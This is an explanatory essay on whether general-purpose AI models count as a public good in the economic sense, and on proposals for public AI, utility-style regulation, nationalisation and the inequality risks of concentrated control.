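# General-purpose AI as a public good: broad access or concentrated control

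## What a public good is, and which parts of an AI system are one

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task without having been built for any one of them. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can each draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. A developer trains such a model by passing huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model uses to compute its output. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Running it is called inference, and each run takes more chip time and electricity.

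Training a general-purpose AI model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. People draw different conclusions from this. Some hold that a model should be open to everyone, like a library or a power grid. Others expect competing companies to spread it faster than a public body could, and others think the most capable models are too dangerous to spread at all. Much of the argument depends on whether AI is a "public good", a term with an exact meaning in economics and a looser one elsewhere.

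### Two properties, four kinds of good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out, this definition has little to do with whether a public body or a private firm provides the good.

Paul Samuelson's three-page paper of 1954, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", supplied only half of the idea of a public good, though textbooks usually credit him with all of it. The paper described what economists now call non-rival goods, which one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. A follow-up paper of 1955, which KEI's *Social Goods* excerpts in a collection of definitions, expressed the difference between rival and non-rival goods in symbols. Let X be the total amount of a good, and X₁ and X₂ the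 amounts that two people consume. For bread, X₁ + X₂ = X, because a slice that one person eats is unavailable to the other. For national defence, X₁ = X and X₂ = X, because each person has the whole of it.

The other half came from Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance and a lifelong friend of Samuelson's. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay or lack permission. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the two-part definition to a paper that Musgrave published in 1969. The familiar two-by-two table first appeared in a textbook that he wrote with his wife Peggy in 1973. With one everyday example in each cell, it looks like this:

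| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

A good's category can change with technology and law. Radio was a public good while anyone with a receiver could tune in, and it became excludable once broadcasters could scramble the signal. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a suggestion that public provision may itself make a good public, since a supplier funded by taxes has no reason to develop ways to exclude people.

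Non-excludable goods are prone to free-riding, in which people benefit from a good without helping to pay for it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so nobody builds the station. Many economists take free-riding to justify paying for public goods through compulsory taxes.

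For years Musgrave thought the central problem was exclusion, because no market will form where a supplier cannot turn away people who do not pay. Samuelson disagreed. In an unpublished 1959 draft, he described a toll collector on an uncrowded road. The collector can exclude drivers, but one more car leaves nobody worse off, so when a driver turns back at the toll, the driver loses and nobody gains. By 1971, as Desmarais-Tremblay shows, Musgrave had come to agree that where non-rivalry and the inability to exclude occur together, non-rivalry is the more basic problem, because an efficient system would not exclude people even if it could.

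Their disagreement matters for AI because a developer can exclude people with a password. If public provision is justified only when people can't be excluded, there is no case for publicly providing a model behind a paywall. Samuelson's argument still supports providing it publicly, as long as serving one more user costs almost nothing.

### The test applied to an AI system

Whether one more user costs next to nothing depends on which part of the system that person uses.

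| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public |
| Secret weights | No | Yes | Club |
| Published weights | No | Hardly, apart from licence terms | Public, or close to it |
| Inference | Yes, once the chips are busy | Yes | Private |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Private |

Research is the easiest part of an AI system to classify as a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the idea of a steam engine as a public good, but not any particular engine. A published method for training a model is an idea in this sense. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues find that the knowledge produced by safety research often behaves as a public good, while the computing infrastructure, funding and specialists the research depends on are rival and excludable.

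Weights are a computer file, and every copy works as well as the original, so they are non-rival whoever holds them. Whether they are excludable depends on what the holder does. If a developer keeps its weights secret, runs the model on its own machines and sells the answers, the weights are a club good. If it publishes them, creating an open-weight model, it gives up most of its power to exclude, though it may formally keep some through a licence. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that Meta's licence for its Llama models contains restrictive terms and allows Meta to revoke it.

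Secrecy can also fail. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta at first offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case. Within about a week, someone had leaked them onto a public file-sharing network. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that lets an image generator imitate a style, citing the risk of misuse, but one person reproduced it in eleven days. Movement between the two cells is one-way, because a developer can publish secret weights at any time but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

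Inference is different because it uses scarce hardware. Tan and colleagues describe open weights on their own as "inert", since somebody has to run them, and running a large model for many people takes a continuing supply of chips. While a data centre has spare capacity, one more question costs little beyond the electricity, much like one more car on Samuelson's empty road. Once the chips are busy, answering one person delays another, or the operator has to buy more chips. The operator can also refuse anyone. Inference is therefore a private good, although the cost of an extra request is close to zero at quiet times. Small open-weight models come closest to being a public good in the full sense because they run on a computer the user already owns.

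A general-purpose model is therefore only partly a public good. Tan and colleagues use the economists' term "impure public good" and compare the situation to a library whose books are free to all, but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must pay a private guide to find anything. In a United Nations University report, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about poorer countries, which may be unable to use an openly licensed model because they lack computing power, data and skilled staff.

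That report is about "digital public goods", a label that is easy to confuse with the economic term. A digital public good is open software, data, content or an AI system that meets nine requirements set by a UN-backed alliance, including relevance to the UN's development goals and a design that does no harm. At the start of 2026 the alliance's registry held 241 verified goods. The university's rector writes in a foreword to the report that no AI system had yet been formally recognized.

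Electricity and library books, two popular comparisons for AI, also fail the economic test for a public good. Electricity from a power grid is rival and excludable, and so is a library book while someone has it on loan. Societies make such things widely available for other reasons. One is what Musgrave called merit wants, needs so important that a community will not leave them to the market even though the market could supply them. His first examples were school lunches, health care and housing for the poor. Someone who says that everyone should be able to use AI may well be making this kind of claim. Showing that inference is a private good does not refute the claim, but the claim does need evidence that AI matters to people as much as Musgrave's examples do.

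### Why one supplier may be cheapest

The gap between training costs and running costs raises a second problem, which is how many firms a market can efficiently hold. This problem matters more for AI than for most products because AI may be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The standard examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The term describes a technology's place in the economy, whereas "general-purpose AI" describes what a single model can do. A white paper from ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, says AI is rapidly becoming a general-purpose technology.

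A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however one divides Q into two parts Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Suppose a firm pays a fixed cost F once and a constant cost c for each unit. One firm producing Q units spends F + cQ. Two firms producing Q units between them spend 2F + cQ, because each pays the fixed cost. The difference is F however they divide the customers.

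Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each unit of use costs $1 to serve. One firm selling a billion units spends $2 billion, an average of $2 a unit. If two firms each train an equally good model and sell half a billion units, each spends $1.5 billion, an average of $3 a unit. The public gets the same billion units but pays an extra $1 billion for the second round of training.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) finds this cost structure in AI companies. ("Foundation model" is a near-synonym for a general-purpose AI model.) The fixed costs include data and skilled staff as well as computing, and the paper cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Adapting a finished model to a particular customer costs far less, and a single inference costs very little. The paper concludes that the market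 tends strongly towards natural monopoly. The summary published by Brookings adds economies of scope, meaning one company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could.

The example treats the rival models as identical, although customers may gain from having a choice, and assumes that the second firm has no effect on how fast the first one improves. It also holds the cost of serving a customer constant, but that cost will rise if chips run short. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the claim that AI is a natural monopoly.

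### The pricing dilemma and three ways out

Even a single firm with no wish to overcharge faces a dilemma over price. With the same numbers, a price of $1 a unit covers only the cost of serving each customer, so the firm never recovers the billion dollars it spent on training, however much it sells. At $2 it breaks even on a billion units, but a person who values a unit at $1.50 goes without, although serving that person would cost only $1. If such people would have bought another 400 million units at a lower price, society loses 50 cents of benefit on each, or $200 million in total, because the firm recovers its training costs through the price per unit.

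This is like Samuelson's toll road, but with the cost of construction included. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan set out the orthodox rule that excluding anyone is inefficient where suppliers can add consumers at zero marginal cost. The rule doesn't settle who pays to build the road.

The classic answer is for the state to cover the billion dollars through taxes and charge users $1, or nothing. Adam Smith assigned to government the works where "the profit could not repay the expense to any individual". In the example, taxation recovers the lost $200 million of benefit, minus whatever harm the taxes do elsewhere, and people who never use the model help pay for it. The government also has to estimate what people would pay, whereas a firm learns from its sales whether a product was worth making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people have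 reason to understate what they would pay if their tax bill depends on the answer.

Another route is temporary exclusivity, as with a patent. The developer keeps others out for a time, charges well over $1, recovers its investment, and later loses its advantage. Goldstein and Salib defend a degree of market power on these grounds, citing the work on innovation for which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. People who cannot afford the high price go without while the exclusivity lasts. The comparison with patents is also imperfect, because a patent expires on a date fixed by law and its holder must disclose the invention, whereas a developer with secret weights keeps its advantage until a rival catches up, the developer publishes the weights or somebody leaks them.

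Governments can also regulate prices, as many do for water and electricity. The paper summarised by Brookings suggests that makers of the most advanced models may need rules like those for public utilities, covering reasonable prices, quality and equal access. In the example, a regulator could hold the price at $2. This removes any rent, which is profit beyond what the firm needs to keep supplying its product, but people who value a unit at $1.50 still go without. A flat subscription with a small charge per use works better. If ten million customers each pay $100 for the year and then $1 per use, the firm recovers its $1 billion and the price of each further use matches its cost. Only people who cannot justify the $100 are left out.

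Each of these routes fits a different part of the AI system. Taxes can pay for weights that everyone may then copy. Exclusivity requires keeping the weights closed. Price regulation applies to inference, which is what companies sell.

### Four meanings of access

So far "access" has mostly meant using a model. People who call for wide access often want something else as well, and the word "democratisation" hides the difference. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers on language processing and machine learning use the word. Of the papers that took democratisation as an explicit theme, 75% did not state its goal and 59% did not explain how it would be achieved. The stated goals were mainly to widen access and use, particularly for people without expertise.

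Seger and colleagues separate four things that AI companies have meant by the word:

- **Using a model** means putting questions to it and getting answers, free or for a fee. A chatbot with a free tier offers this and nothing more. At scale it depends on inference, the rival part of the system.
- **Modifying a model** means studying it, adapting it and building on it. Published weights allow this for people with the skills and hardware. There are many arrangements short of publication, including supervised access for chosen researchers. Some projects go further and open up the making of the model: more than a thousand volunteers, with funding from the French government, helped to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
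- **Sharing a model's profits** means receiving part of the money it earns, through taxes, donations or payments to the people whose writing and art went into the training data. Money is as rival as bread, and a person can receive it without ever touching the model.
- **Deciding how a model is run** means having a say in who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. Elections and legislation can provide this, and so can citizens' assemblies whose members are drawn by lot.

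Public control over AI can conflict with public use of it, as when voters decide to restrict access to a dangerous model. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that discovers drugs but can also design toxins. Only a small group of researchers would gain much from using it, so a society might limit its use to them and still make the resulting medicines available to everyone. Publishing a model's weights involves a similar conflict. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended open release as a way to keep the technology out of the hands of "a centralised, unelected entity". Yet his company made that decision alone, on behalf of everyone the release would affect.

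Seger and colleagues conclude that giving people a say over decisions about AI comes first, because wider use, modification or profit-sharing is worth having only if the people affected would want it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with a scale for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic control of its AI. Seger and colleagues' argument is a persuasive warning against treating availability as good in itself, but it is harder to act on because somebody has to decide who counts as affected. A parliament can't represent a model's users in other countries, and open consultations hear only from people who choose to take part. Seger and colleagues find assemblies drawn by lot from many countries the most promising remedy. Meta has run some, but the company itself decided whether to hold them.

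## The case for AI as a resource everyone can use

Advocates of AI as a public resource argue from what AI is for, what developers made it from and what may happen to people who go without it. They seldom rely on the economic definition of a public good, because inference, the part most people need, does not meet it. They mostly take access to mean using a model. Some also want people to be able to modify models, share in the profits or decide how developers run them, and each of these goals needs its own argument.

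### Five premises and what each supports

One premise is that AI is an input to most other activity. The legal scholar Sitaraman (2026) writes in *AI as a Public Utility* that the businesses American law has treated as utilities have mostly been "means to other ends". The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for publicly funded AI, describes railways, power grids and libraries in much the same way. If the owner of such an input raises its price, clinics, schools and software firms all pay more, and so do the people they serve. The owner can also favour one customer over its rivals. This is a reason to insist on fair terms but not to make AI free, since people pay for electricity, which is also an input to nearly everything.

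Advocates also say that serving an extra user costs little. This is true of model weights, and of inference when there are spare chips. It supports letting people copy weights for free and pricing inference close to what it costs to run. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) favour wide access but doubt that inference can stay free without limits. They imagine 1.47 billion smartphone users whose phones each send 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion a second worldwide. That total depends heavily on the assumed rate. At one request a minute per phone, it would be about 25 million a second, or 3,600 times lower. Even so, a free service with a fixed number of chips will have to ration them once enough people use it.

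The argument also assumes that much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Suppose a use of a model costs $1 to serve and is worth 80 cents to a researcher and 50 cents to other people who learn from the published result. The researcher won't pay $1, so the work doesn't happen, although it would have produced $1.30 of benefit. A 20-cent subsidy would lower the price to what the researcher is willing to pay. If the service were free, people would also use it for things worth 10 cents to them and nothing to anyone else, each at a cost of $1. Some uses, such as generating spam, even impose costs on others. Benefits to others therefore justify only a subsidy, and only for the uses that produce them.

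Another argument for broad access is that developers built their models on public knowledge. The Public AI Network traces AI's algorithms to decades of public research, and its training data to "mountains of interviews, articles, and books". Crowcroft and colleagues conclude that a company that sells the results only to people who can pay is privatising the benefits of public knowledge. They point out that patents and copyrights expire, and that public libraries lend books to rich and poor alike.

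One objection is that learning from public works does not normally create a debt. A doctor who studied in a public library may charge patients, and the books are still there for other readers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, consider a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people who passively benefit from a public good do not usually owe anything for it. They answer that AI developers are not passive, because they gathered public knowledge on an industrial scale to build something valuable from it. Tan and colleagues add that the supply of new public knowledge may dwindle, because contributions that people once made to shared projects like Wikipedia and the programmers' forum StackOverflow increasingly go into private products. For example, a programmer who corrects a commercial coding agent gives the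 company valuable training data.

The point about active use is a good one, but it doesn't establish how developers should repay the debt. They could pay taxes, compensate writers, publish their research or offer cheap service. Humanity's contribution to AI is therefore a more direct argument for a share in the gains than for free use.

The last premise is that people without AI may be cut off from economic and civic life. In *Access to Generative AI*, Chen, Ziad Reslan and Kim Malfacini (2026) write that a technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people can't take a meaningful part in society without it. Crowcroft and colleagues think this is already starting to happen in schools, recruitment and public services. They also worry about merit, because someone who buys a premium AI service can "borrow" abilities that others spent years acquiring, so the rewards of skill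 go to those with money.

This is the best argument for free use, but it is partly a forecast. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who are sympathetic to it, judge that for many ordinary purposes AI is not yet necessary to secure anyone's human rights. The policy it supports also depends on how people without AI are excluded. A free basic service is enough if they need AI to fill in a benefits form. But if they need it to compete for jobs against applicants with better models, even a good basic service will leave them behind, and only something close to equal access will help.

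None of these premises is enough to justify public ownership, because a government can subsidise use, regulate prices, tax profits or hand out vouchers while the models stay in private hands. The case for public ownership also requires the claim that private owners will make decisions the public cannot correct from outside. The Public AI Network makes this claim. It argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it, and that companies may leave a market instead of complying. It cites Meta's 2024 decision not to release a Llama model in the European Union.

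### What the advocates of public AI propose

The Public AI Network credits the phrase "public AI" to the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders. The network defines public AI by three features. Everyone can use it, free or at cost. The public has ultimate control over how it develops. Its funding is stable enough to keep what it produces public permanently, which rules out the common pattern in which a well-meaning project runs short of money, accepts private investment and then has to serve its investors. A company's free chatbot may be open to everyone, but it isn't public AI because the public doesn't control how it develops.

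Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the organisation Open Future, set a narrower goal. They want governments to ensure that there is always at least one fully open-source model with capabilities close to those of the best proprietary ones. For a model to be fully open-source, its developer must release the code, data and documentation as well as the weights, so that other people can study how the model was made and rebuild it. To reach this goal, they recommend support for open-source projects, public computing power and investment in skilled people.

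The two papers differ over how much the public needs to own. The Public AI Network's plans include "vertically-integrated public utilities", which would run everything from the chips to the finished service. Sieker and colleagues advise against trying to own every layer, and prefer a public institution that coordinates many contributors. They rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness", according to how open a project is, whether it serves a public purpose and who controls it:

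| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open components from a company | PyTorch, Meta's software for building models |
| 2 | A company's platform that serves a public purpose | Hugging Face Hub, where people share models |
| 3 | Public computing power | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | A fully open model trained on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
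| 6 | Public data, model and computers | Alia, from Spain |

The scale helps a government see which part of a project is still private. It doesn't measure how good a model is or how many people use it, so a project at level 6 may matter less to the public than one at level 2.

Tan and colleagues, writing for machine-learning researchers, doubt that open-source AI will widen access on its own, though many of those researchers expect it to. The most popular open models mostly come from companies, which can stop publishing them. In January 2026, one of Meta's small Llama models was getting six million downloads a month on Hugging Face, against 170,000 for a comparable OLMo model. A company that runs its own model can also improve it by training on users' corrections, whereas the records of an open model's use are scattered among everyone who hosts it. Tan and colleagues propose public money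 for the stages after training, such as hosting and further refinement, accountable institutions to run those stages, and commitments to openness from private firms.

Schneier and Sanders see public AI as a way to influence companies. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they compare it with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders (not the co-author) for the public to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. They expect companies to tolerate this because a government that owns their shares will want to protect its investment with favourable policies. They would rather have governments tax the energy that AI companies use and, alongside regulation, build public AI to shape the technology directly. The worry about shares is serious for anyone who wants the public both to profit from AI and to restrain it.

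### What is owed to people in other countries

In most of these proposals, a government or group of governments serves its own residents. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask what the holders of an advanced technology owe to everyone else, and they begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations. After a Flemish surgeon made a similar device public in 1723, forceps became standard practice within a decade. By contrast, when a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

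Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from technologies as important as AI. They think people probably also have a separate right to a say in how such technologies are governed. A person can benefit materially without using a model, which matters because two billion people lack internet access and could not open a free chatbot.

The argument about shared knowledge is one of five that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer. Another appeals to human rights. If a technology is the only way, or the best practical way, to secure someone's health or education, that person has a claim to it. States have the first duty to meet that claim, but if they fail, the duty can pass to anyone able to help, including companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

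Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from beneficence sets no upper limit on the good people should do. If people can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. Advanced AI costs a great deal to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that what matters is the cost relative to the benefit, which could be vast. This reply works better for a finished model than for one that nobody has built yet. A developer that shares a finished model loses some sales, but if developers know in advance that they will have to share, they may invest less. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that someone still has to work out how to preserve the incentive to innovate.

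They also argue from fairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a rich country, and neither did anything to deserve the difference. Part of the reason to look to technology rather than money for a remedy is that rich countries are not transferring enough money, and that technology can sometimes get around the institutions that make aid slow. Mobile phones brought information and business opportunities to poor countries this way.

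The remaining argument concerns the world economy, whose rules bind people who never agreed to them and profoundly shape their lives, much as a state's laws do. If a state must justify its laws by sharing the gains of cooperation fairly, the same duty may apply across borders. Readers who think duties of justice stop at the border will reject this argument, though not necessarily the one from human rights. For AI, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect a mix of measures, including open release of models, services free at the point of use, state provision and international action.

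### Four designs

People who agree that AI should be a public resource disagree about which institution should provide it. The main designs differ in who pays and who makes the decisions.

| Design | Who pays | Who decides | What a user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with public hosting | The developer for training; taxpayers or donors for hosting | The developer, up to the release; after that, each person or body that runs a copy | A model to download and modify, and a hosted version free or at cost |
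| Public option | Taxpayers, or users at cost | A public body, for its own service only | A public service alongside the private ones |
| Public utility regulation | Customers | The company, within rules that a legislature or regulator makes | A private service on fair terms |
| Public ownership of the developers | Taxpayers, and the former owners if they receive no compensation | The government, or a body it appoints | Whatever the new owner decides to offer |

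**Open weights with public hosting.** A developer publishes a model, and a public or non-profit body runs it for people who lack the computers to run it themselves. Tan and colleagues describe a working example, the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated computing power from several countries and lets people use models such as Switzerland's Apertus for free. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric serves researchers who want to examine or alter the inner workings of open-weight models. This design also crosses borders most easily, because anyone with an internet connection can download the weights.

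A free host must decide whom to serve when demand exceeds its capacity. Crowcroft and colleagues suggest borrowing rules from network engineering, among them "max-min" fairness, which gives as much as possible to whoever receives least. Suppose a host can answer 12 requests a minute, and three users want 2, 4 and 10. An equal split would give each user 4, but the first needs only 2. That leaves 10 for the other two, or 5 each. The second needs only 4, so the third receives 6. The two lighter users get everything they asked for, and the heaviest gets 4 fewer than requested. A weighted version could give a hospital a larger share than a hobbyist, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

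A **public option** is an AI service that a public body runs in competition with private ones. The Public AI Network expects this to help even people who never use it, because a company can't overcharge or neglect its customers for long if they have a cheap and reliable alternative. The public body could build its service on open weights instead of training a model from scratch. The network also wants public options for computing power and datasets, which small businesses could use to build their own products.

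A public option leaves private companies free to do as they like, which makes it politically easier than regulation but also limits its reach. Voters gain control of only one service, and it puts pressure on the others only if it is good enough that their customers would switch. A cheap but mediocre service would protect the people who depend on it without changing how private companies behave.

**Public utility regulation** leaves the models in private hands and places duties on their owners. Sitaraman quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he sees a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water", and explains what "utility" has meant in law. Utility rules have covered railways, telephone companies and banks, and, at various times, wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shoed horses. Lawmakers never had a strict test for what counted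 as a utility and reasoned by analogy instead.

A typical utility provides a service that other activities depend on. Customers can't resell the service to one another, which gives the provider power over them. Competition is also usually weak, for one or more of these reasons: the market is a natural monopoly or close to one, the service becomes more valuable as more people join it, as a telephone network does, customers find it hard to switch, or the firms need to connect with each other, as national postal services do.

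A hosted AI model fits the first part of this description well, since many other businesses rely on it as a service. Published weights are a poor fit because anyone with a copy can run the model or pass it on. The case for utility regulation depends on how weak competition in AI is, which remains disputed.

In Sitaraman's account, the law was meant to do much more than keep prices low. Lawmakers also wanted reliable service across a whole territory, equal treatment of similar customers and a check on private political power. The law often protected other businesses, such as firms that had to ship goods by rail. Because regulated companies sometimes benefited too, some critics regard the entire field as a case of industries capturing their regulators.

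To apply this law to AI, Sitaraman asks which layers of the industry warrant regulation and which tools suit each one. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali distinguishes chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and considers cloud computing the most pressing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud market and have business interests in the layers above it. Ali compares the layers to coal, railways, power plants and factories. When railways carried 90% of America's coal, the states and Congress regulated railway rates. The chip layer is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, holding what an LPE Project article calls a monopoly. But US regulators have little power over a factory in Taiwan, and the article focuses mainly on the risk that a war or natural disaster could disrupt TSMC's supply.

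A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) recommends three tools from existing utility law. Non-discrimination rules would require a cloud company to offer similar customers the same terms, so that it couldn't give a favoured AI developer priority access to scarce chips. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to move their data and software to another provider. Structural separation would go further by forbidding a company to own both the infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. This would remove the motive for favouritism, so the regulator would no longer have to catch each instance. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wants such a split along with federal charters and safety testing. The title refers to the Glass–Steagall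 Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

Rules for cloud computing would mainly help companies that build models. Ordinary users would gain only if those companies competed on price and quality. To give individuals a right to be served, a regulator would also have to require model companies to accept every customer or offer an affordable basic service. Utility regulation can also be combined with the other designs. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) uses "public AI" to cover both publicly owned layers and utility-style rules for private firms.

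**Public ownership of the developers.** In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners should not control. Ackerman points out that staff at the leading companies say publicly that AI might kill everyone, while sceptics suspect that such warnings are a way to attract investors. Outsiders cannot see into the companies, so they cannot tell whether a catastrophe is developing or the warnings are a fraud. Ackerman concludes that the owners do not deserve the public's trust in either case.

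This dilemma supports taking control away from private owners only if the danger is real. If the companies are exaggerating what they have built, nationalisation would mean the public buying something worth much less than its price, and prosecution would be the better remedy. Yet even if the danger is real, a government that regards a model as a weapon of mass destruction is unlikely to let everyone use it. Ackerman's argument is about who should control AI, and acting on it could well lead to less use.

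Many readers assumed that Ackerman wanted the government to buy the companies and so rescue their investors. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman answers that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French owners who received large sums when their government nationalised industries in the 1980s. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs. This plan faces considerable legal obstacles. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and a power to direct production is not obviously a power to seize a company.

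Schneier and Sanders have doubts about a public shareholding, but their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the government should nationalise the two companies if investors abandon them. It could then align their models with democratic values instead of profit. The price would be low, but taxpayers would take on whatever problems had driven the investors away. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of half the stock and a public wealth fund.

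Even on the left, writers disagree about whether public ownership would put the public in charge. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a nationalised industry, and describes workers as perhaps the largest group with a stake in how it develops. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that employers want AI in order to cheapen labour and that a change of owner would not alter this. In the IELP Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), one contributor argues that public ownership brings strong oversight by officials, but that most people would not call it democracy when a small group of experts makes technical decisions without much transparency.

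### If private services are already cheap

All four designs face the objection that the market is already solving the problem. As Tan and colleagues describe it, companies offer advanced models cheaply or for nothing, their products are polished, and their costs are falling fast. They reply that "access is not governance, and it is not sovereignty". People who use a chatbot today have no say in its rules, cannot inspect it, and have no assurance that it will be available next year. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 will be Meta's last Llama model as the company turns towards closed models. They also mention that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool, Qwen Code, in April 2026.

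They also doubt that free services are really free, since users often give up their data in exchange and have few ways to object to what a company does with it. The Public AI Network suspects that today's low prices won't last. It says social media companies and app stores also attracted customers with a good offer, then raised prices and let quality slip once it had become hard to leave.

The examples from Meta and Alibaba show that a company can withdraw an offer, but not that anyone ended up without a usable model. If people could move to another cheap service, they were only inconvenienced. A school or hospital that has built its systems around one model would lose more. Public services are not permanent either, because a new government can cut their budgets. Published weights give the strongest protection, since anyone who has downloaded an old Llama model can, at least in practice,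 keep running it even if Meta never releases another. But the old copy falls further behind newer models over time.

The reply is more convincing on accountability, because a low price does not give anyone a say. Dissatisfied customers can only leave, but citizens can also vote, complain to a representative or demand an inquiry. These options matter little unless someone can check what the model does. Tan and colleagues report that outside auditors often can't confirm which version of a company's model they are testing, or whether it is the one the public uses. They suggest that public funding should come with a right to audit, an archive of past versions, and a rule that those who run the computers be separate from those being evaluated. Governments already spend a good deal on AI from private firms, and could write the same conditions into those contracts without building their own model.

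## The case that control by a few firms deepens inequality

The proposals for public AI rest largely on what people are owed. Another argument for them is that inequality will deepen if a few firms control the most capable models, even if everyone can use a chatbot. This argument combines five causal chains, and any one could be wrong without undermining the others. They harm different people and depend to different degrees on weak competition.

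| Chain | Who loses | Kind of access at stake | Does it hold among fierce competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and feedback | Customers, who pay more | Using a model | No |
| Selective access | Firms that get the best models late | Using a model | Only if all the leading developers hold back |
| Countries | Countries without developers | Sharing profits, deciding | Lost profits: no. Dependence: yes, if the competitors are all in one or two countries |
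| Work | Workers whom AI replaces | Sharing profits | Yes, but different people gain |
| Politics | Citizens with little money | Deciding | Partly |

### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

The argument from scale starts with the cost structure described earlier, in which training is expensive and each further use is cheap. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their paper on natural monopoly, Korinek and Vipra (2024) compare AI companies with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many platforms competed fiercely for years, often at a loss, until most gave up and the one or few survivors earned monopoly profits.

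Rising training costs could similarly force developers out of the market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled each year. Suppose customers pay developers $12 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $1 billion a year to keep up. Twelve developers can break even. If the cost triples and the market doesn't grow, only four can. If the market triples too, twelve still can. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

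A developer with fewer rivals can charge more. In a theoretical model from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the markup from market power is proportional to 1/(1 − s), where s is the firm's market share. If a firm's share grew from 25% to 90%, this markup would become 7.5 times as large. The extra money goes from customers to shareholders and senior staff, which increases inequality to the extent that they are richer than the customers.

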